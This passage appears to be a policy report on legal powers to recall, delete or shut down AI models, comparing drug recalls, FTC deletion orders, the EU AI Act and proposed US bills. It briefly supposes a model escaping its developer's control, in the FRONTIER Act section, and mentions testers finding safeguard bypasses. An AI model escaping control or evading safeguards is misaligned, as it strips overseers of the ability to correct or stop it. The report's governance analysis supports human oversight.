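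Hosted access is different because the user holds nothing an inspector could count. A chip's location in Virginia doesn't show whether the person using it is in Copenhagen. The operator's logs can help locate the user, and the operator can cut off access immediately, whereas nobody can remotely disable an ordinary chip after it reaches China.

### Effectiveness checks in drug and device recalls

Recalls of medicines and medical devices have a more routine check. Under a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulation, 21 CFR 7.42, the recall plan sets how far down the distribution chain the recall goes. This "depth" might be wholesalers, pharmacies or patients. The plan also sets what share of recipients, or "consignees", to contact to check that they received the notice and acted on it.

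FindLaw's *Recall strategy* reproduces the five levels. Applied to a programme of 200 organisations, about the size of Project Glasswing, they would work like this:

| Level | Share contacted | Organisations contacted | Chance of reaching at least one of five that are still connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All | 200 | 100% |
| B | More than 10%, less than 100% | 21 to 199 | 43% to 100% |
| C | 10% | 20 | 41% |
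| D | 2% | 4 | 10% |
| E | None | 0 | 0% |

The last column uses the standard sampling formula and assumes random selection. Level C would miss all five more often than not, even though it sounds fairly thorough. For a small programme of approved testers, level A takes little more work and is much better. At half an hour per call, 200 calls would take one person about two and a half weeks.

A checker can reach an organisation and still miss a problem. According to LegalFix, which reproduces the same regulation, the checker may visit, telephone or write, and is normally the company that made the product. By telephone, a checker will find a pharmacy that never opened the letter, but probably not one that is knowingly selling the drug and lies about it.

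The company must therefore also report figures that the FDA can compare. CustomsMobile's *21 CFR 7.53* lists them: how many recipients the company notified, how many replied, how many did not, how much stock they returned or corrected, and the results of the effectiveness checks. The FDA can also ask for the names of those that did not reply. An authority restricting a model could use such names to choose which testers to visit, because a tester that ignores two notices is a better candidate than one chosen at random.

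### Passing the notice down the chain

A drug company often knows its wholesalers but not the pharmacies they supply. In a recall, it writes to the wholesalers, identifies the affected batches, and tells them to stop selling and pass the notice on. The *RRT Best Practices Manual* (2025) from AFDO, an association of American food and drug officials, uses the term "sub-recall" for a wholesaler's notice to its own customers about an unchanged product. Every tier has to keep a list of its own customers, and one missing list can prevent the notice from reaching everybody below that tier.

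A notice about Fable 5 would go from Anthropic to AWS, then to the vendor of the claims software, and then to the insurer in Chicago. AWS could pass it on as a sub-recall because it supplies the model unchanged. The vendor has built the model into a product with a different name, so its customers might not recognise a notice about "Fable 5". The vendor would have to write its own notice explaining which of its features used the model.

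The FDA also recognises that a company can't always check its own recall. An older FDA manual, *Monitoring and Auditing Recall Effectiveness*, gives as examples recalls that extend to individual consumers and recalls that involve confidential business records. Anthropic would have the second problem with AWS's customers, because it cannot see their logs. An authority could let AWS report to it directly on those customers, then check a sample of the reports.

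### How many products come back

Many vehicle owners do nothing even after they receive a recall notice. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, has long estimated that owners get about 75% of recalled vehicles repaired on average. In recent years Carfax, which sells vehicle histories, has counted more than 50 million vehicles on American roads with an unrepaired recall.

Recalls work much less well for household goods than for cars. In 2017 the Consumer Product Safety Commission reported that companies had corrected about 65% of recalled products overall, but only about 6% of those already in consumers' hands. The overall rate is higher because it includes stock still in warehouses and shops. Car makers can find owners through registration records, while makers of household goods rarely know who bought their products.

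Business customers of a hosted model resemble car owners, because the operator has their names and billing details. The operator can also switch the model off without their help. People who have downloaded a model's weights are more like toaster owners. If a government recalled a model that anyone could download, the response would probably be closer to the 6% figure than the 75% figure, especially since the model would still work perfectly.

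An authority should also avoid relying on the completion rate alone to judge compliance. If a platform switches off one million accounts but one tester keeps a copy of the weights, the completion rate is above 99.9%, but that copy could matter more than all the closed accounts.

### Orders to delete a model

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers from unfair and deceptive business practices, has gone further than a recall by ordering companies to destroy models built on data they should not have collected or kept. If an order covered only the data, a company could delete it and keep most of the benefit.

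In January 2021 the commission announced a settlement with Everalbum, whose Ever app stored people's photographs. The company had told users that it would apply face recognition only if they turned it on, but it was on by default for most of them. It also kept photographs that it had promised to delete when people closed their accounts. It had used images from the app to develop face recognition technology that it sold to businesses under the name Paravision.

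The order gave Everalbum 30 days to delete the photographs and videos of people who had closed their accounts. It gave the company 90 days to delete the numerical descriptions of users' faces it had made without their express consent, and any model or algorithm developed "in whole or in part" from users' images. Everalbum had to confirm to the commission that each of the three deletions was complete, in a written statement sworn under penalty of perjury.

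Everalbum paid no fine, and losing the models may not have hurt it much. Paravision told reporters it had already released a newer model in 2020 that used none of the app's data. The same order would hurt a developer with no replacement ready far more.

The commission used the remedy again in 2022 against WW, formerly Weight Watchers, over a diet app that had collected children's data without their parents' permission. WW had to destroy the data and any algorithms built from it, and pay $1.5 million.

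The December 2023 order against Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, also affected other companies. From 2012 to 2020, Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of shops to look for suspected shoplifters. The commission alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches, and that staff then followed, searched or publicly accused innocent customers. Rite Aid agreed not to use face recognition for surveillance for five years. It had to delete the images and any models developed from them, and direct third parties that had received the images to do the same.

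The requirement covering third parties is the most relevant to a restricted AI model and also the hardest to enforce. Rite Aid could swear to what it had deleted, but it could only tell a software supplier to delete the supplier's copy. The supplier had not signed the settlement. It might comply to avoid trouble with the commission or a customer, but its reply to Rite Aid would not be a sworn statement to the government. Rite Aid closed its last shops in October 2025, so it now has little ability to follow up.

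None of these sworn statements proves that a model is gone, since a hidden copy leaves no outward sign. They mainly make a named company liable if a copy turns up later. The commission's orders normally last 20 years, during which it can demand further sworn reports and documents, and each violation can cost the company more than $50,000. That should deter a company whose engineers know about a hidden copy and might talk, but it is less useful against a forgotten backup.

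### What an order on an AI model could borrow

The recall report would be the easiest measure to copy. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department could have told Anthropic to list every platform and tester that had either restricted model, and to report a week later which of them had confirmed that it was off. Anthropic already knew the names, so this would have taken it a few days. The main drawback is that the report would reveal which organisations were testing a powerful hacking tool. The department would have to keep the names secret, as it could with a list of approved users.

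As ZTE's pay records suggest, an authority that receives a letter claiming a shutdown should check it against records that the company made for some other purpose. For a hosted model, these might be bills, staff timesheets or fault reports. If a tester swears that it stopped using Mythos 5 on 12 June but its engineers reported a fault in the model on 15 June, the tester has to explain the discrepancy. This check requires an official who knows which records to request, but no new technology.

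Escrow would help enforce the promises Anthropic made on 30 June. The government's known threat is to bring back the licence requirement, which is too blunt for a small breach. If Anthropic put a deposit in escrow, the department could take a small part of it and leave the model on. But the deposit would have to be large enough to matter to a company with billions of dollars in quarterly revenue, and a small developer might not be able to afford a similar deposit.

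The bureau's ordinary fines are a weak substitute. The maximum civil fine is twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher (Peters 2026, *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*). Peters, who heads the bureau's enforcement work, told Congress that this was too low to deter violations. Twice the price of a chatbot subscription is far below $374,000, so the $374,000 limit would apply to each violation.

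A coordinator like ZTE's is harder to justify, and makes more sense for a developer that the government has caught in a lie. ZTE accepted one after admitting hundreds of violations and then lying about them, whereas Anthropic had admitted nothing and had obeyed the June letter within hours. A coordinator with access to all of a developer's systems would also be one more person who could leak the weights. Appointing one is also too slow for an emergency. ZTE settled in June 2018 and its coordinator was not named until August, while the whole licence requirement on Anthropic lasted 18 days.

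The replica servers show that an inspector who checks only a label or a status screen during an announced inspection may be looking at something prepared for the visit. She should choose the server herself, watch the staff run a prompt on it, and compare the result with the logs. The bureau would need more inspectors with the technical training to do this.

An authority could borrow the FTC's phrase "in whole or in part" to cover models derived from the restricted one. The phrase would cover a copy that someone had trained further and renamed, but it could also cover a hospital's small model for sorting letters if 200 of its 50,000 training examples came from Fable 5. An order should therefore exempt derivative models that lack the dangerous ability, though someone would have to test them, and the hospital would need to know whom to ask.

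The FTC's timetable would not have suited the June case. If the department had ordered deletion on 12 June with deadlines of a month or more, the deletions would have been due after Lutnick withdrew the controls. With a shorter deadline, customers that obeyed promptly would have lost any versions they had trained on their own records, while those that ignored the order would have kept theirs.

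## Statutory powers to withdraw a model

The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export rules written mainly for goods, software and technical documents. Under European Union law, officials can have a model itself recalled, and members of the US Congress have proposed several bills that would give an American official a similar power.

### What the European Commission can do

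The EU AI Act gives the European Commission sole authority to enforce its rules on general-purpose models such as Claude. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the documents a provider has to keep and any other information it needs to judge whether the provider is complying. If that isn't enough, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk (one that could do serious harm across the EU), Article 92 lets it test the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The provider must then give access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code.

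Under Article 93, the Commission may request that a provider restrict supply of a model, withdraw it or recall it where "necessary and appropriate". The article requires an evaluation before the Commission can request measures to reduce a systemic risk, but not before it requests a recall. In an emergency, the Commission could therefore probably request a recall first and test the model later, although a provider would argue that this was disproportionate.

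The Commission can fine a provider that ignores a request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion. The same limit applies to a provider that gives misleading information or refuses access for testing. The provider can respond before the Commission fines it, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

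The Commission may also talk to the provider before making a request, and if the provider promises to reduce a systemic risk, it can issue a decision making that promise binding. Anthropic's promises of 30 June had no comparable basis in American law.

Providers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission's enforcement powers, including fines, only took effect on 2 August 2026, so it could not have used them during the June shutdown. The Commission proposal that led to the 2026 amendments to the Act did not change Articles 91 to 93.

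#### Companies that have built on a recalled model

Article 93 is addressed to the provider. If the Commission asked Anthropic to recall a model that AWS was running in Frankfurt, Anthropic would have to get AWS to switch it off. The Commission could not fine AWS under these provisions unless AWS was itself the provider of a model.

A German software company that had built the model into a product for hospitals would receive no request either. If it used hosted access, its product would stop working properly when the model was switched off. Article 93 gives such a company no transition period, hearing or compensation, so it would depend on its contract for any of these.

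If the company had downloaded the weights, its product could keep running after the recall. The Act lets national authorities order the withdrawal or recall of an AI system that presents a risk, so they could act against the product. They would have to find each product and deal with its maker separately.

A company that modifies a model heavily can become a provider in its own right. The Commission's 2025 guidelines generally set the threshold at a third of the computing power used to train the original model. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less, so most companies that adapt a model would not be subject to Article 93.

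It is unclear whether the Act covers early testers. It does not cover research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but supplying a model for business use can count as putting it on the market, even if it is free. The Act would probably apply to a European bank that used Mythos Preview every day to repair its own software, but might not apply to a laboratory that only measured the model's abilities.

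The Act has no equivalent of the recall report that American drug companies file. The Commission could ask Anthropic under Article 91 for evidence that a model had been switched off, but that evidence would not include AWS's logs for Bedrock.

### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

The most detailed American proposal is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which went to House committees on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Its sponsors included Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, two of the four House members who had questioned Lutnick about the June order. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes how the bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a broader draft that Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released in June.

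Section 8 of the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk must be that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute in a listed way, such as by giving help with a cyber weapon "that is not publicly available" or by escaping its developer's control.

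It is doubtful that Amazon's finding would have met that test. Anthropic showed that other public models could find the same flaws, which suggests that this help was already available. But that comparison would not have settled the matter, because the bill's separate exclusion for information available elsewhere applies only if the other source is not a foundation model. Officials would have done better to rely on what Fable 5 could do if its safeguards failed completely.

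#### Models covered

The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning by the developer. The official in charge could raise that threshold but not lower it. This is a weakness, because developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing, and the Secretary would have no power over a dangerous model below the threshold.

Each order has to identify the model, as the June letter did, but it would automatically extend to any version made by changing that model's weights, including a fine-tuned copy with a new name. It would also cover models developed after the order and trained "in substantial part" on the original's outputs.

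These rules extend an order from the named model to what people make from it. Mythos Preview came before Mythos 5, so an order naming only Mythos 5 would still not have covered it. The Secretary could amend the order to add the preview, but somebody in the department would have to notice the omission.

An order that suspended only deployment would leave another gap, because some testers would keep their access. The bill's definition of "deploy" excludes supplying a model to a third party mainly so that the third party can develop or evaluate it. Cisco was using Mythos Preview to protect its own systems, which looks like deployment, but a safety laboratory measuring the model's hacking skills would be evaluating it. The Secretary would have to restrict development as well, or specify which testers could continue.

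#### Who would have to obey

An order would bind the developer, its affiliates and their successors. It would also bind anyone who knows of the order and "acts in concert or participation" with them in the activity it restricts. American courts use nearly the same wording for injunctions, so judges would have experience applying it.

The section does not name cloud platforms, but AWS would clearly be taking part in the deployment if it kept serving Fable 5 after learning of an order. A vendor that passed the model on to its own customers might also be taking part. The bank in Charlotte is less clearly doing so, because it only sends prompts and reads the replies. The Secretary could still mention these companies in the order, because the bill lets a restriction apply to particular people, uses or "channels of access".

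This is a great improvement on the June letter, but an order would bind only companies that had heard of it. The Secretary would have to publish final orders but not the provisional ones that come first, so the department should send each provisional order to every known host on the day it serves the developer.

The rule on derivative models has a similar limit. If a laboratory in another country trained its own model on Fable 5's replies after an order, the rule's wording would cover that model. But the order would probably not bind the laboratory, because it would not be acting together with Anthropic.

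#### Deadlines and review

The Secretary could begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary view of the risk. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary explained in writing why there was no time. If Lutnick had served such an order on 12 June, the deadlines would have been:

| Step | Latest date |
|---|---|
| Secretary sends the order to Congress | 15 June |
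| Anthropic applies for a hearing | 22 June |
| Secretary decides, if Anthropic applied on the last day | 22 July |
| Provisional order lapses | 27 July |
| A final order issued on 26 July lapses | 24 October |

At the hearing, the Secretary would have to hand over the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supported it. A final order would require a written finding and last up to 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding based on the facts at that time. Every order would also have to state what would end it, which Anthropic did not know in June. The Secretary would have 14 days to answer a request to lift an order.

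Except for constitutional claims, nobody could challenge a provisional order in court until the Secretary had issued a final one. A restriction as short as June's could therefore begin and end without a judge reviewing the evidence. Under this rule, Legion LegalTech's ordinary statutory claims would have been premature.

The penalties are heavier than the bureau's ordinary civil fines. A person bound by an order could owe up to $10 million for each day a violation continued, and could face up to ten years in prison if the violation was wilful.

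Section 8 has no procedure for showing compliance. It requires a timetable for obeying the order, but no certification, log retention or list of the companies that have confirmed they switched the model off. The Attorney General would have to find a violation and sue. Under another part of the bill, the largest developers would have to hire a licensed independent organisation with access to their records "at any time", according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The organisation would assess how they manage risk, but the Secretary could reasonably ask it to check a shutdown too, at least on the developer's own systems.

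#### Could the department still use export law?

The bill would make Section 8 the only way for the government to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would stop the department from using another statute to avoid Section 8's hearing and time limits. But Lutnick justified the June letter by citing the risk that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models. If a future Secretary gave the same reason, the department could argue that it was acting on a different ground and did not need Section 8.

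A court might consider what officials had said about hacking as well as the wording of the letter. A clearer rule would specify which law applies when both could cover the same danger. Without one, officials would still have reason to prefer the export power, because it has no 45-day limit and does not require a catastrophe.

### The three bills in December

Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version. Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer released draft text of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December in a statement carried by Targeted News Service. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day.

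*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, whereas the July FRONTIER text would have stopped states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports.

The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. The July text's rules on hosts, testers and time limits may not carry over to it.

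The MONITOR Act would require a developer to obtain approval before releasing an advanced model, after an assessment by an independent organisation. This would make it easy to spot a model being sold without approval. It would be less useful in a case like Fable 5's, where the trouble appeared after release. The government would then need to suspend the approval, and the model's hosts and customers would still have to act on the suspension.

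The SAFE AI Act draft goes furthest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use or release. They would therefore see a preview before outside testers did, so an order should be less likely to overlook it. The Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) also describes civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

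Hashim and colleagues note that the emergency power would start almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months. In the meantime, the Secretary could halt a model before the new evaluators had tested anything, and would have to rely on existing staff or on reports from companies such as Amazon.

None of the three bills is law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then must be reintroduced.

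### Requiring a working off switch

An order to withdraw a model works only if the developer can carry it out. In 2024, California's legislature tried to address this with SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". The final bill defined this as stopping the model's training and shutting down the model and all its derivatives where the developer controlled them.

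Limiting the definition to "controlled" copies was sensible, but it left out those that are hardest to reach. It would have excluded the Claude models on the Pentagon's systems, which Anthropic could not shut down. Whether it covered copies on Bedrock, which AWS runs, would have been open to dispute.

SB 1047 partly covered this by placing duties on data centres. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, objected in *California’s Bill to Regulate Frontier AI Models Undercuts More Sensible Federal Efforts* (2024) that data centres would have to monitor customers who might be training models and be ready to shut those models down. It criticised the result as "a series of kill switches", but a restriction that has to work on several companies' machines does need a way to shut the model down at each company.

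Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He agreed that California could not wait for "a major catastrophe" before acting, according to an analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), but he objected to the bill's focus on the largest and most expensive models.

On 23 July 2026, Ted Lieu, another of the four members who had questioned Lutnick, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act with the Republican Nathaniel Moran. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in some emergencies. If Congress passed this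 bill alongside one of the Commerce bills, it would have to decide which department was in charge, or a developer might receive conflicting orders.

### What the state laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 impose similar duties from 2027, and Illinois will later require independent audits.

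None of these laws lets a state official take a model off the market. California can seek a fine of up to $1 million from a developer that fails to report an incident or breaks its own published safety plan. An incident report may lead another authority to act. But if a tester finds a bypass before anyone is hurt, the developer might not have to report it, because such a bypass does not fit easily into SB 53's list of incidents.

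| | What it covers | Whom it binds | How compliance is shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models on the EU market | The provider | Documents on request, and tests by the Commission |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Named models above 10²⁶ operations, and later versions | The developer, affiliates, and others who knowingly take part | No set procedure for an emergency order |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Very large models and derivatives the developer controls | Developers, with separate duties for data centres | Outside audits of the developer |
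| SB 53 | Risk plans and incident reports, with no power to withdraw | Large frontier developers, for most duties | Published plans and reports to the state |

California published recommendations for mandatory safety standards on 18 November. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* includes them among several current proposals that would allow an emergency shutdown. If California and the Commerce Department both had this power, a model could be suspended in California but lawful in Nevada, and platforms would have to restrict it by location.

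### Should there be a standing power?

The June order is the best argument for a statutory power to withdraw a model. A statute could give the department clear authority, give developers a public standard to meet, require official notice to customers, and bind the platforms that run the model. It could also apply to American users, who can misuse a hacking tool as easily as foreigners can. Maloy, the Republican sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, argues that the bill would give developers "clear rules".

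Supporters of a federal law disagree about how strong it should be. In July, the Institute for Law & AI opposed the Great American AI Act as drafted but wanted a similar bill that overrode fewer state laws and gave federal officials somewhat stronger powers. Schiff (2026) argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that Congress had already failed by leaving social media companies to regulate themselves.

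Opponents worry that the law would do harm. ITIF argued in 2024 that California's rules would seriously hinder the development of advanced models and encourage each state to write its own rules. A federal power would prevent that variation if it replaced the state rules, but the December bills leave stronger state laws in place. A US order also would not affect foreign models with open weights, so attackers could switch to one while American hospitals and banks lost the tools they used for defence.

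Officials could also misuse the power or be wrong. "Imminent" is a matter of judgement, and a Secretary who wanted to punish a company could describe a distant risk as a near one. Bureau of AI, in an article for companies' risk managers, points out that a law can authorise a shutdown in one sentence without settling what evidence should trigger it. Definitions can take a long time to settle. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, a reportable "critical" incident still had no agreed definition.

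The same think tank discussed a proposal for compulsory tests by CAISI, under which developers could release a model if the centre missed its deadline. It concluded that such a requirement is only as strong as the centre's staffing. An understaffed department can still issue an emergency order quickly, but it may not know whether the danger is real or whether the model has been switched off.

These objections are good reasons to limit the power, but they don't favour the present arrangement. Officials have already shut down a model under that arrangement, which probably limits them less than any of these bills would. The July FRONTIER text is a sound starting point because it requires reasons, deadlines and a way to get the restriction lifted. Its bar on early court review most needs to change. A judge could hear an urgent challenge within a week or so, while the model stayed off to protect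 the public. The prospect of early review would also make it riskier for a Secretary to act on a weak case.
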